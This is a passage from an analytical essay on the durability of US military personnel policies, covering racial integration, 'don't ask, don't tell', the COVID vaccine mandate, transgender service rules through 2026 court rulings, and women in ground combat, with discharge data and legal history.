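| Service | When it gave up segregation | Why separate units stopped working | Part played by the order |
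|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Policy announced in February 1946, applied slowly | The wartime draft brought in more Black sailors than separate crews and shore jobs could absorb | None at first; the committee later won better terms for stewards |
| Air Force | Planned from 1947, carried out from 1949 | It had too few Black pilots and crews to staff and rotate separate flying units | Planning came first; the committee approved the plan and publicised its success |
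| Marine Corps | During mobilisation for Korea | It needed trained men for its combat units, whatever their race | Slight |
| Army | In Korea and the training camps from 1950, everywhere by November 1954 | Black replacements piled up while white units ran short | Large: the committee had ended the quota |

Operational need best explains the decisions to integrate. All four services found separate units wasteful, and two were moving toward integration before Truman signed the order. MacGregor agrees, though as an official Army historian he may be drawn to an account in which commanders responded sensibly to military facts. In the Army, however, the order helped create that need. The surplus of Black replacements was so large partly because Fahy had ended the quota, and with the quota in place the Army could have kept separate units much longer.

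Wartime need explains less well why the order survived afterward. The Army shrank after the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but it kept breaking up Black units for another sixteen months and did not bring any back. An Air Force general had told the committee in 1949 that he would be among the first to recommend dropping integration if it weakened the service. Integration produced good results in Korea and Europe, which removed that reason for reversing it.

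The Fahy Committee played a large part in getting the rules changed but did little to protect them afterwards. It had disbanded by the summer of 1950, and compliance stalled until the Korean War forced it. A supervising body that can embarrass an organisation may win a better rule, but somebody still has to check whether the organisation obeys it.

Merging units probably did the most to make reversal harder. In October 1952 the Army had about 196,000 Black enlisted soldiers. To separate them again, it would have had to pull them out of their companies, build new units around them, fill the jobs they left and run duplicate training. In March 1951, when the Eighth Army had 84 Black combat units, its inspector general had warned that integrating them all in wartime would be an intolerable administrative burden. Separating them again would have been at least as hard. At a meeting in June 1951,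 Frank Pace, who followed Gray as Army secretary, urged caution because a step towards integration would be much harder to retract once the Army had taken it. Nobody tried to resegregate, so this difficulty is an inference from the Army's size, not a measurement.

The order's timing was also lucky. Until 1951 a new president could have cancelled it with little disruption, and most people had expected Truman to lose the election of November 1948. He won and stayed in office until January 1953. By then the forces in Korea had integrated and integration in Europe was well under way. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had told senators in 1948 that complete integration would leave Black soldiers with the minor jobs because the competition would be "too rough", but he let the process finish. This does not show that the difficulty of reversing integration deterred him, since by 1953 he had little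 to gain from stopping it.

Another explanation is that officers who had grown up under the new rule rose to senior command. Collins remarked in August 1950 that younger Americans were more relaxed about race than the senior officers who made policy. But the commanders in Europe changed their minds within a few years, while they held the same jobs, so direct experience seems to have changed attitudes faster than the promotion of younger officers did. General Edward Almond, though, who had led a Black division in the Second World War and a corps in Korea, still opposed integration twenty years later. An officer commissioned in 1954 would have reached the highest ranks only in the 1970s or later, when civilian law had changed as well, so the effect of a new generation is hard to separate from the effect of the law.

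Civilian law also made resegregation harder. In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and in a companion case, *Bolling v. Sharpe*, it applied the same principle to the federal government. A president who wanted to resegregate the Army would then have needed to defeat a constitutional challenge as well as revoke an order. The last Black unit closed six months after the ruling, so legal and organisational barriers have both existed for almost the whole period since, and nobody can say which would have been enough alone. They also strengthened each other. Civil rights leaders used the Army's success to argue for wider change, and some white veterans came home with different views about race.

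### Survival, content and compliance

Truman's order stayed formally in force because he left it in place when he dismissed the committee, and his successors did not need to renew it. Its scope grew at first. The committee read "equality of treatment" as requiring an end to segregation, though the order did not say so, and McNamara extended the principle beyond military bases.

Compliance came much later than the order itself. The Army took eighteen months to write a regulation that matched the order and almost five more years to break up its last Black units. It also kept limiting the number of Black soldiers. After dropping its Army-wide quota, it set ceilings for individual units, such as 12 per cent in combat units. The services gave up racial quotas only in the 1960s. Checking only whether the order was still in force would not have revealed these delays and limits.

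Military practice could again fall short of Truman's order. In January 2025 President Donald Trump, in his order *Restoring America's Fighting Force*, told the Defense Department to abolish its diversity, equity and inclusion offices and to allow no preference based on race or sex. In September 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the military's equal-opportunity complaint system and said that it would end anonymous complaints. Neither measure revoked Truman's order or contradicts its wording, which promises treatment "without regard to race" but requires no permanent office or complaints procedure. A government can therefore remove most of the offices and procedures that later leaders built around the order without changing it. Mixed units would remain, because that is now how the forces are organised. But a soldier passed over for promotion because of race depends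 much more on those offices and procedures, and could lose a practical remedy even though the order still promised equal treatment.

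## Gay and lesbian service: what changed when Congress wrote the rule into statute

Truman had kept desegregation away from Congress. When Bill Clinton tried in 1993 to end the ban on gay and lesbian troops by order, Congress wrote the ban into statute, and supporters of repeal needed seventeen years to get a second statute removing it. Because the ban had previously been a department directive, its history allows a direct comparison of the two forms.

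### The department's own rule

Air Force rules allowed some gay airmen to stay, and in 1978 a federal appeals court told the service to explain why it had discharged Leonard Matlovich, a decorated sergeant who had said he was gay. The Defense Department responded to rulings like this by removing the exceptions. On 16 January 1981, four days before President Jimmy Carter left office, it amended Directive 1332.14, its policy on discharging enlisted troops. The amendment made discharge mandatory for a homosexual act, an admission of homosexuality or a homosexual marriage, unless service members could show that they were not homosexual. But it also gave everyone accused a hearing before a board, and most could leave with an honourable or general discharge if their record deserved it.

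The department did not ask for public comment. It explained in the Federal Register (1981) that court decisions had cast doubt on its procedures, that the services needed clear guidance quickly, and that the subject was a military and personnel matter. In 1979 it had voluntarily published a draft revision of the same directive for comment, and then dropped it.

Ronald Reagan's administration kept the ban. Lawrence Korb, who became an assistant secretary of defence in 1981, recalled that the Carter administration had announced the policy and that his office had to write the directive implementing it. That directive, issued in January 1982, remained in force until the Department of Defense's *Enlisted Administrative Separations* (1993) replaced it. Any defence secretary in those years could have lifted the ban by signing a new directive, but none wanted to.

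### Congress takes over the decision

Clinton had promised in his 1992 campaign to "lift the ban". On 29 January 1993 he told his defence secretary, Les Aspin, to draft an executive order by 15 July that would end discrimination based on sexual orientation in the forces. Meanwhile the services stopped asking recruits about their sexuality. Members of Congress who wanted to write the old policy into law agreed to wait until after committee hearings. Aspin sought advice from RAND, a research institute, which concluded that sexual orientation was by itself "not germane" to who may serve.

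The hearings went against Clinton. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, favoured what he called a "don't ask, don't tell" approach, and in July Clinton announced a compromise along those lines. The services would judge people on their conduct and would not ask about orientation. If service members said they were gay, commanders would presume that they intended to engage in prohibited conduct, but the service members could try to prove otherwise.

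Congress put its own version of the compromise into the annual defence authorisation act rather than leaving it to the department. Clinton signed the act on 30 November 1993, and the provision became section 654 of Title 10 of the US Code. Its three grounds for discharge were essentially those of the 1981 directive. In the statute's findings, which OpenJurist's *10 USC 654* reproduces, Congress also declared that the Constitution gives it alone the power to make rules for the forces, and that nobody has a constitutional right to serve.

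Supporters of the law argued that people with a propensity for homosexual acts created an "unacceptable risk" to morale, discipline and unit cohesion. They added that the forces were all-volunteer, so nobody had to accept these terms. Opponents answered that no sound study had found such harm and that the military was wasting trained people.

Clinton and his successors could no longer end the discharges by order, because only Congress or a court could remove "don't tell". "Don't ask", however, was a department policy that any defence secretary could withdraw. Section 654 did not forbid the services from questioning recruits, and Congress expressly left the department free to start asking again.

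The department also defined the statute's terms. Its first regulations said that "homosexual orientation" was no bar to service and defined orientation as a sexual attraction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Don't Ask, Don't Tell* (2010), the department reportedly deleted the statement that orientation was no bar in early 1994, at the urging of certain senators. It then redefined orientation as an "abstract sexual preference", distinct from any intention to act on it. Later that year a Navy board kept Lieutenant Zoe Dunning, who had told a rally "I am a lesbian", because it accepted that she had described only her orientation. In August 1995 the department's lawyers issued a memorandum that ruled out this defense. Because the rule was now a statute, senators had a text to hold the department to, and a broad reading of it did not last long.

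### Discharges under the directive and under the statute

The table gives discharges for homosexuality by US fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The figures through 2009 come from the Congressional Research Service. The last figure comes from Towle (2011), *Pentagon Discharged 261 Service Members Under ‘Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell’ in 2010*, and includes eleven people from the Coast Guard.

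| Year (directive) | Discharges | Share of active force | Year (statute) | Discharges | Share of active force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1,817 | 0.088% | 1994 | 617 | 0.038% |
| 1982 | 1,998 | 0.095% | 1995 | 757 | 0.050% |
| 1983 | 1,815 | 0.085% | 1996 | 858 | 0.058% |
| 1984 | 1,822 | 0.085% | 1997 | 997 | 0.069% |
| 1985 | 1,660 | 0.077% | 1998 | 1,145 | 0.081% |
| 1986 | 1,643 | 0.076% | 1999 | 1,034 | 0.075% |
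| 1987 | 1,380 | 0.063% | 2000 | 1,212 | 0.088% |
| 1988 | 1,101 | 0.051% | 2001 | 1,227 | 0.089% |
| 1989 | 996 | 0.047% | 2002 | 885 | 0.063% |
| 1990 | 941 | 0.046% | 2003 | 770 | 0.054% |
| 1991 | 949 | 0.048% | 2004 | 653 | 0.046% |
| 1992 | 730 | 0.040% | 2005 | 726 | 0.052% |
| 1993 | 682 | 0.040% | 2006 | 612 | 0.044% |
| **Total** | **17,534** | | 2007 | 635 | 0.046% |
| | | | 2008 | 634 | 0.045% |
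| | | | 2009 | 428 | 0.030% |
| | | | 2010 | 261 | |
| | | | **Total** | **13,451** | |

These totals probably miss some people. The Advocate (2011) reported that the official figures often left out the National Guard, and put the unofficial total under the statute at no fewer than 14,316. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2011), an audit for Congress, calculated that these discharges made up about 0.37 per cent of all departures from the active forces between 1994 and 2009.

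The forces shrank from about 2.1 million people in the 1980s to about 1.4 million by 2000, so the share of personnel discharged is a better guide than the number. The Congressional Research Service compared the average share before 1993 (0.068 per cent) with the average from 1993 onwards (0.057 per cent) and found no statistically significant difference. Discharges were falling when Congress acted and then rose for seven years, which the averages don't show. Still, the figures give no sign that codification alone made the rule much harsher or milder in practice.

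Enforcement varied considerably while the statute's wording stayed the same. A department review in 1998 attributed the rise in discharges to service members who said they were gay, most of them junior and new to the service. Advocacy groups blamed "witch hunts". The sociologist Charles Moskos suggested that saying one was gay had become the quickest way to leave with an honourable discharge. After 2001, with the country at war, discharges fell by almost two-thirds in eight years. Gay-rights lawyers thought commanders had become reluctant to lose capable soldiers, but a Pentagon spokesman dismissed this as "fanciful analysis".

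### The proposal to suspend the statute

Barack Obama took office in 2009 having promised to end the policy, but he was unsure of the votes in the Senate. That May the Palm Center, a research institute in California that favoured repeal, offered him a way to act alone. Belkin, Frank and colleagues (2009), in *How to End “Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell”*, argued that Congress had already given presidents the necessary power in 10 U.S.C. 12305, known as the stop-loss law. They read it as working like this:

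1. The government calls members of the reserves to active duty against their will. In April 2009 nearly 94,000 reservists and retired troops were serving on these terms.
2. While they serve, the president may determine that particular members of the forces are essential to national security.
3. For those members, he may suspend "any provision of law relating to promotion, retirement, or separation".

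The services had kept soldiers past the end of their contracts by using the president's power to suspend laws on separation. Section 654 was also a law about separation, so the Palm Center's lawyers argued that the president could suspend it too. They also pointed out that section 654 required discharges "under regulations prescribed by the Secretary of Defense", which they said left the secretary to decide how officials investigated a case. And they argued that the president, as commander in chief, shared authority over who remained in the forces during an emergency. They hoped Congress would find it easier to repeal the statute once gay troops were serving openly without trouble, but they accepted that only Congress or the courts could end the policy permanently.

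The Congressional Research Service took the view that the services could not use stop-loss to delay a discharge once an investigation had confirmed homosexual conduct. Army guidance from 2004 excluded such soldiers from stop-loss. The guidance is better evidence of how the Army used stop-loss than of what the law allowed, because the stop-loss statute applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

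The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Belkin and colleagues claimed that the military had in effect suspended the ban during the 1991 Gulf War. If it had, discharges should have dipped and then recovered, but the table shows 941 discharges in 1990, 949 in 1991 and 730 in 1992.

The Center for Military Readiness, which supported the ban, accused the Palm Center in *Palm Center Trial Balloon Shot Down* (2009) of asking Obama to nullify the 1993 law by ignoring it. The charge overlooks the legal argument but has some force. Congress had written the stop-loss law to keep enough trained people in wartime, and had later passed a specific statute on who must leave. A president who used the general stop-loss power to override the specific statute would have risked a lawsuit and a fight with Congress.

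The protection from an order would also have ended when the last involuntary reservist went home or when a later president withdrew it. Anyone who had come out in the meantime could then have faced discharge.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, endorsed the plan in June 2009, according to the Palm Center's *New Endorsements For Executive Order On Gay Troops* (2009). Obama did not adopt it, and the Los Angeles Times' *No rush to end ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’* described his strategy as "don't rush". In its own later account, the Palm Center (2017) credited the plan with making it harder for Obama to blame the Senate for the delay.

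### How Congress repealed the statute

In March 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, narrowed enforcement as far as he thought the statute allowed. Only a general or admiral could now discharge an enlisted member for homosexual conduct. Third parties had to make accusations under oath, and officials could not use what someone had told a lawyer, a priest or a psychotherapist. The Department of Defense's *Revisions to Regulations Implementing 10 USC 654* applied the changes at once to every open case.

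In September 2010 Judge Virginia Phillips of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled section 654 unconstitutional in a case brought by the Log Cabin Republicans, a gay-rights group. On 12 October she ordered the department to stop enforcing it anywhere. The department began to comply, but about a week later an appeals court suspended her order. The department then let only five senior civilian officials discharge people under the statute. Gates urged Congress to repeal it before judges could impose the change overnight.

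At the end of November a Pentagon working group published its study of how to carry out repeal. It had asked troops how an openly gay colleague would affect their unit's ability to get the job done, and it reported that 70 per cent expected a positive effect, a mixed effect or none. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that 32 per cent had given the "mixed" answer, and that the same results could be reported as 82 per cent expecting a negative effect, a mixed effect or none. About 30 per cent expected a purely negative effect and 18 per cent a purely positive one.

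Supporters tried twice to pass repeal as part of the annual defence bill, and both times the Senate failed to bring the bill to a vote. A separate bill then passed the House by 250 votes to 175 and the Senate by 65 to 31, and Obama signed it on 22 December 2010. It did not end the ban immediately. Congress set these conditions:

1. The defence secretary had to receive the working group's report, which he already had.
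2. The president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to certify that the department had prepared new regulations, and that repeal was consistent with readiness, effectiveness, unit cohesion, recruiting and retention.
3. Sixty days then had to pass.

The Department of Defense's *Repeal of Don't Ask Don't Tell and Future Impact on Policy* told the services that nothing would change until then. In early July 2011 the appeals court put Phillips's order back into effect, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Court Halts DADT Enforcement* reported that the Pentagon would obey. The three leaders signed the certification later that month, and repeal took effect on 20 September. The appeals court then set aside Phillips's judgment because the law she had struck down no longer existed. Her ruling therefore gives no protection against a new ban.

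A bill introduced in 2009, the Military Readiness Enhancement Act, would have replaced section 654 with a ban on discrimination, so that the Department of Defense could not refuse, discharge or demote anyone because of sexual orientation. The act that passed, reprinted in Justia's *10 U.S.C. § 654* (2018), deleted section 654 without adding that protection or a right to sue. From September 2011, open service depended on department policy, as the ban on gay and lesbian service had until 1993. In 2015 the department added sexual orientation to its equal-opportunity policy, which it can also rewrite.

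### Why open service has lasted

A year after repeal, Aaron Belkin and eight co-authors, some of whom taught at military academies, published *One Year Out*. They compared survey answers from before and after the change, looked at recruitment and retention, observed units, and interviewed service members and experts. They also sought out retired generals and admirals who had predicted disaster. They found no overall damage to readiness, cohesion or morale. Belkin had campaigned for repeal, and the researchers had no comparison group because the whole military changed on one day. Even so, they would probably have noticed a large drop in enlistment or a wave of resignations.

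Compliance in daily life is harder to judge. In a 2021 study based on interviews and a survey of serving troops, McNamara and colleagues found that many LGBT members were still careful about whom they came out to. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical of gay troops as a whole.

No president or defence secretary has announced a return to the ban, so open gay and lesbian service appears to remain the policy in late 2026. The Trump administration has abolished the department's diversity offices and, as The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Dealt Humiliating Blow in Woke War* reported, gone to court to discharge transgender troops. Gay and lesbian troops and transgender troops all gained the right to serve openly through department policy, and the same leaders have had power over both policies, so legal form cannot explain why only the gay and lesbian policy has survived.

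One possible explanation is that a new ban would be more disruptive than the old one. A research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in 2010 that 66,000 gay, lesbian and bisexual people were serving, though the Congressional Research Service knew of no independent check on that figure. Most of them hid their sexuality under the old ban, so the services discharged only a few hundred a year. Many are now known to their commanders, and the services pay benefits to their spouses. Under a new ban, the services would have to either discharge many trained people or keep them while rejecting gay, lesbian and bisexual recruits.

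A new ban would face a stronger constitutional challenge than the 1981 ban did, because the Supreme Court struck down criminal penalties for gay sex in 2003 and required every state to allow same-sex marriage in 2015. Judges still tend to defer to the military, however.

A lack of political demand probably protects gay troops more than the risk of lawsuits or the loss of trained people, since neither stopped the administration from acting against transgender troops. The administration has shown no similar wish to remove gay troops, perhaps because the harm that opponents predicted never appeared and most of the public had favoured open service even before repeal. If low demand explains why the policy has survived, we do not yet know how well it would withstand a defence secretary determined to end it.

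### Britain changed the rule without changing the statute

Britain's Ministry of Defence also barred gay men and lesbians, arguing that their presence would damage morale and fighting power. In 1994 Parliament decriminalised homosexual acts in the forces but still allowed the forces to discharge people for them. English judges could overturn the ban only if it was irrational, so they upheld it in 1995, though some doubted that it was wise.

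The Royal Air Force discharged Jeanette Smith and Graeme Grady under the ban on gay personnel, and they took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999), the court ruled that the investigations and discharges had violated their right to private life. The Ministry of Defence had relied largely on a survey of troops' attitudes to defend the ban. The court held that hostility towards gay colleagues could not justify the ban by itself, any more than hostility towards people of another race could.

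The government lifted the ban on 12 January 2000 and issued a code of social conduct that applied regardless of sexual orientation. Commanders asked whether someone's behaviour had harmed, or was likely to harm, the unit's effectiveness. The 1994 provision allowed discharge but did not require it, so the ministry could make the change without Parliament's help. An American defence secretary could not have done the same, because section 654 provided that a gay service member "shall be separated".

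Belkin and colleagues reported that two-thirds of British male troops had said beforehand they would not work with gay men, but that fewer than half a dozen people resigned. The ministry's review found "no discernible impact" on recruitment. These results influenced the American debate, and they show that soldiers' survey answers may not predict what they will do.

Parliament removed the 1994 provision only in 2016. By then it had no practical effect, because regulations made in 2003 and then the Equality Act 2010 had banned employment discrimination based on sexual orientation, with no exception for the forces. A British defence secretary who wanted to restore the ban would have to get that law changed and defend the new policy under the human-rights convention, while an American one would only have to issue a new directive and defend it in court.

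### Congress ends a vaccine mandate

Congress can also remove a military rule that the department wants to keep. On 24 August 2021, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered all service members to be vaccinated against COVID-19. He argued that the forces needed healthy troops ready to deploy, and the services already required many other vaccines. Most troops complied, but the services discharged more than 8,000 who refused.

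Opponents in Congress objected that the services had rejected nearly all requests for religious exemptions and were dismissing trained people while the Army was missing its recruiting targets. Congress first limited the penalty, requiring in the defence act for fiscal 2022 that anyone discharged solely for refusing the vaccine receive an honourable discharge or a general discharge under honourable conditions. A year later, it ended the mandate through section 525 of the act for fiscal 2023, which gave Austin thirty days to rescind his memorandum. He and the White House opposed the provision, but President Joe Biden signed the act on 23 December 2022 because it also authorised the year's military programmes and a pay rise. Austin rescinded the order on 10 January 2023.

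Congress had used the same kind of annual bill against Clinton in 1993. A president who vetoes such a bill puts the rest of the defence programme at risk over one personnel rule. Section 654 fixed the policy for as long as the statute stood, whereas section 525 cancelled one memorandum and left the department free to issue another. Section 525 also did not require the services to take back the people they had discharged. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the services to offer them reinstatement.

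## Transgender service and women in combat: rules the next government could rewrite

Four defence secretaries have rewritten the US rules on transgender service since 2016, and Congress has never settled the question by statute. The rules on women in ground combat are also department policy, but they have changed more slowly and, until recently, only to open more jobs to women.

A transgender person's gender identity differs from their sex at birth. Some transgender people have gender dysphoria, a medical condition in which the mismatch causes serious distress or makes it hard to function. Until 2016 the armed forces' medical standards kept nearly all transgender people out. Since then the rules have mostly depended on the diagnosis and its treatment.

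### Four rewrites in nine years

| Change | Instruments | When it applied | Recruits | People already serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Memorandum by Defence Secretary Ashton Carter, 30 June 2016 | At once for those serving; January 2018 for recruits, after a six-month postponement | Eligible once stable for 18 months after dysphoria or transition | Could serve openly and change gender |
| 2017–2019 | Memorandum by President Donald Trump, August 2017; policy by Defence Secretary James Mattis, February 2018 | April 2019 | Eligible if stable for 36 months in their birth sex; barred if they had transitioned or needed to | Kept Carter's terms if diagnosed under them; otherwise had to serve in their birth sex |
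| 2021 | Executive order by President Joe Biden, January 2021; department rules under Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin, April 2021 | Discharges stopped at once; the full rules followed in three months | Much as in 2016 | Could change gender again |
| 2025 | Executive order by Trump, 27 January 2025; policy by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, 26 February 2025 | Recruitment paused on 7 February; discharges went ahead after a Supreme Court order of 6 May | Barred by any history of dysphoria, with very few waivers | Disqualified on the same grounds |

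Carter had set up a working group in 2015, partly because psychiatrists' revised diagnostic manual no longer classed being transgender as a disorder in itself. According to *Talbott v. United States of America* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the group expected "minimal impact on unit cohesion", a negligible effect on readiness and very small medical costs. Carter also relied on a RAND study. In an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling in the same lawsuit, *Talbott v. United States of America* (2025), different judges stressed the study's caveats. RAND had little data on how many transgender people were serving or what care they needed. It found that hormone treatment could keep someone from deploying for a year, but expected few people to seek it at any one time.

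Trump said in 2017 that Carter had not shown that the change would leave effectiveness, cohesion and budgets unharmed. Mattis convened a panel of military and medical experts, and cited deployability, privacy in shared quarters and cost as reasons for his policy. He took the 36-month requirement from the standard for recruits with a history of depression. He also let people diagnosed under Carter's rules continue serving under those rules, because they had a "reasonable expectation" that the department would honour its terms and because it had already invested in them.

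Biden's order agreed with Carter about the evidence and added that the service chiefs had told Congress in 2018 that they knew of no problems with cohesion. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. His own order declared gender dysphoria inconsistent with high standards for readiness and cohesion, and also for "honesty, humility, uniformity, and integrity". Hegseth's policy disqualifies people even if they had dysphoria only in childhood. It allows waivers only for people who have never "attempted to transition".

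Mattis's protection for people already serving therefore lasted only as long as the department chose to keep it. When a published Q&A raised the possibility of exempting them again, the department answered that someone expressing what it called a false gender identity could not meet military standards. Many of these troops had told their commanders and doctors that they were transgender because an earlier policy allowed it, which made them easy to find. An internal promise of fair treatment can thus leave people more exposed if a successor withdraws it.

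### How many people the changes affect

Estimates of the number of transgender people in the US military vary almost twelvefold, partly because one includes part-time troops. In 2014 a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated 15,500, including the reserves and the National Guard. In 2016 RAND estimated that between 1,320 and 6,630 were on active duty. A survey that year, which Judge Cornelia Pillard cited in her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's 2025 ruling, suggested 8,980 on active duty.

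Medical records give a smaller number. Military Times' *Transgender troops granted class action lawsuit against government* (2026) reported an Associated Press figure of about 4,240 people diagnosed with gender dysphoria across the active forces and reserves, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the military. This is probably the best guide to how many people Hegseth's policy affects, because the policy works through medical history, but the figure leaves out anyone who avoided a diagnosis or had one only before enlisting. It also depends on earlier policy, because troops needed the diagnosis to get treatment. Pillard remarked that the government could not say how many people the policy would exclude.

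The department spent just over $52 million on treating gender dysphoria in active-duty troops between 2015 and 2024, or about $5 million a year, which is small by military standards.

The department has been discharging transgender troops since 2025. It offered more money to people who left voluntarily than to those it forced out, and put many on paid leave while it processed them. *Transgender Troops Handed Major Win in Fight Against Trump’s Military Ban* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Judge Ana Reyes, who is hearing the main lawsuit, called the departures of those who took the offer "not voluntary" because people who refused it risked financial penalties.

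### How long the courts held up each ban

Litigation delayed Trump's first ban by more than a year. Between October and December 2017, four federal district courts issued preliminary injunctions that blocked parts of his memorandum while the lawsuits continued. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the injunctions, and in January 2018 the military began accepting transgender recruits.

After Mattis issued his policy, courts began to lift the injunctions. In January 2019 the D.C. Circuit lifted one because the new policy differed substantially from Trump's memorandum and plausibly relied on professional military judgement. The Supreme Court suspended two more that month, and the last ended in March. The department applied the policy in April, twenty months after the memorandum, and Biden reversed it in January 2021. The lawsuits had kept the ban from taking effect for almost half of the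 time it could have been in force.

Courts also held up the second ban, but for much less time, about forty days. Reyes issued an injunction on 18 March 2025, calling the ban "soaked in animus and dripping with pretext". She delayed the injunction to allow an appeal, and the D.C. Circuit suspended it on 27 March before it took effect. A judge in Washington state blocked the ban nationwide that day, in *Shilling v. United States*. Law360's *TALBOTT et al v. TRUMP et al*, a log of the litigation, records that another appeals court refused the government's request for an emergency stay on 31 March. On 6 May the Supreme Court suspended the Washington order without giving reasons.

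Part of the difference may come from the Supreme Court's action in 2019, which gave the government a precedent for asking the court to intervene early. The court has since made injunctions of this kind harder to get, ruling in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025 that district judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. A soldier who wants protection must now usually sue individually or belong to a certified class, a group on whose behalf the named plaintiffs bring the case.

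### The two readings of the 2025 policy

In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to keep Reyes's injunction suspended during the appeal. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, argued as follows:

1. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court had treated a state's ban on certain gender treatments for minors as a rule about medical use, rather than about sex or transgender status. Hegseth's policy likewise turns on a medical condition, so judges should not apply the stricter test they use for sex discrimination.
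2. Even under a stricter test, courts owe the military great deference on who should serve.
3. Hegseth had evidence. A 2021 department study suggested that up to 40 per cent of people with the diagnosis would be unfit to deploy at some point in the following two years. A 2025 review rated the evidence for hormones and surgery low to moderate in strength. The policy also served the forces' interests in privacy and in separate physical standards for men and women.
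4. Hostile remarks by officials cannot invalidate a policy that also serves a legitimate purpose.
5. People who lost their posts could get them back, or receive back pay, if they eventually won.

Reyes had objected that the 40 per cent figure meant little without the rate for other troops. Katsas thought it very unlikely that the rate for the whole force was close to 40 per cent, because the services screen recruits so strictly. He is probably right about the average, but troops who had recently received another serious diagnosis would be a closer comparison, and the judges had no figure for them.

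On 1 June 2026 a different panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the plaintiffs already in uniform could stay while the case continued. Judge Robert Wilkins accepted that saving money and keeping units ready were legitimate aims, but he found that they did not explain three provisions. The policy excluded people with any history of dysphoria, however old. It denied waivers to people who had ever tried to live as another gender, apparently even by their choice of clothes. It also sent everyone it disqualified through administrative separation, which the forces generally use for misconduct, whereas troops with other medical conditions are individually assessed for fitness.

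Wilkins also relied on the government's concessions. Its lawyers had offered no evidence that people with dysphoria lack honesty or integrity, and they did not dispute that the serving plaintiffs, who together had 130 years of service and more than 80 commendations, had met every military standard. He concluded that the policy rested at least partly on a wish to harm an unpopular group, which the Constitution does not accept as a reason. Judge Judith Rogers reached the same result even under the lenient test the government wanted.

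Judge Justin Walker dissented. He argued that the Constitution leaves the make-up of the forces to Congress and the president, and that the plaintiffs could not cite one binding precedent for overriding them. He added that every administration for a decade had changed the policy. His argument leaves judges little room to stop a policy that uses a medical label to exclude a group. Wilkins's argument depends heavily on statements that a more careful administration would have left out.

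Wilkins joined Walker in ruling against the recruits. Wilkins reasoned that ending a career does more damage than delaying one, and that the forces had no record on which to judge people who had not yet served. Rogers would have protected the recruits too.

Both sides used the Mattis policy, which Biden had revoked in 2021. Katsas cited its findings as evidence that Hegseth had acted on considered judgement. Wilkins cited its exemption for people already serving and its three-year limit on medical history as evidence that the department could pursue the same aims less harshly. He was not opposed to every restriction, since he had been on the 2019 panel that lifted the injunction after Mattis revised the first ban. Still, all six votes across the two rulings on whether the 2025 ban could apply to the serving plaintiffs matched the party of the president who had appointed the judge. How strongly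 a court checks a new rule may therefore depend on which judges hear the case.

### What is in force in December 2026

Hegseth's policy still applies to almost everyone. The appeals court put its June ruling on hold so that the government could seek further review, but on 17 November it refused, by two votes to one, to keep the ruling on hold any longer. The order protects 27 service members, according to Metro Weekly's *Court Rejects Trump Bid to Discharge 27 Trans Troops* (2026). The legal journalist Chris Geidner read its narrow scope as an attempt to avoid the fate of the nationwide injunction in *Shilling*.

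Reyes agreed to certify a class on 30 June 2026, though The Advocate's *Transgender troops just won a major ruling in their fight* reported that she refused to include everyone who merely "wishes" to enlist. On 3 December she defined three groups: applicants, serving troops who faced involuntary discharge, and those who had left under the voluntary scheme. Certification means a final judgment could cover thousands of people, but it does not by itself stop anyone's discharge. Reyes has set the trial for 4 to 15 January 2027.

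The Supreme Court could step in before then. In August the government asked it to review the June ruling, and the plaintiffs replied that this was premature. SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll’s jury award* (2026) reported that the justices would consider the request at their private conference on 4 December. The court's recent decisions favour the government. In June it upheld a state rule that kept transgender girls out of girls' sports. In November it set aside a ruling in favour of a transgender prisoner and told the lower court to reconsider, according to Watermark Out News' *Supreme Court faces new questions over trans rights and equal protection* (2026).

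If the justices uphold the ban, the next president can still withdraw it by order. But if they rule it unconstitutional, no later president can bring it back unless the court overturns that ruling.

### Women in ground combat

Women's exclusion from combat was partly statutory until the early 1990s. Laws dating from 1948 barred women from combat aircraft and warships, while the Army kept them out of ground combat by policy. In 1988, under Ronald Reagan, the Defense Department adopted the risk rule, which closed a support job to women if the danger of combat, hostile fire or capture was at least as great as in the combat units the job supported. The rule replaced stricter policies that varied by service, and it opened about 30,000 jobs to women.

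In the 1991 Gulf War, missiles reached troops far behind the front, which made it hard to argue that rear areas were safe. Congress repealed the aircraft ban that year and the warship ban in 1993. In January 1994 Defence Secretary Les Aspin replaced the risk rule with a narrower exclusion, which took effect that October. Women could hold any job they qualified for, except in units below brigade level whose main task was direct ground combat. The exclusion still closed about 220,000 of the forces' 1.4 million posts to women.

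The exclusion weakened during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, before anyone repealed it. Aspin's rule barred the Army from assigning women to ground combat units, so commanders "attached" them instead. Women medics, drivers and searchers went on patrol with infantry and came under fire. In 2005 Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, tried to write the exclusion into statute. The Army objected, and Congress settled for a requirement that it be notified of changes, which became 10 U.S.C. 652.

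On 24 January 2013, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta rescinded the 1994 rule with the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The services had until January 2016 to open their remaining jobs or argue for exceptions. Only the Marine Corps asked to keep infantry and similar jobs closed. It had tested mixed and all-male units, and the all-male ones did better on 69 per cent of the tasks. Critics replied that group averages are weak evidence about a woman who has met the standard for the job. Carter rejected the request and announced on 3 December 2015 that he would open every post.

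### The duty to warn Congress

Section 652 worked like this in Carter's case:

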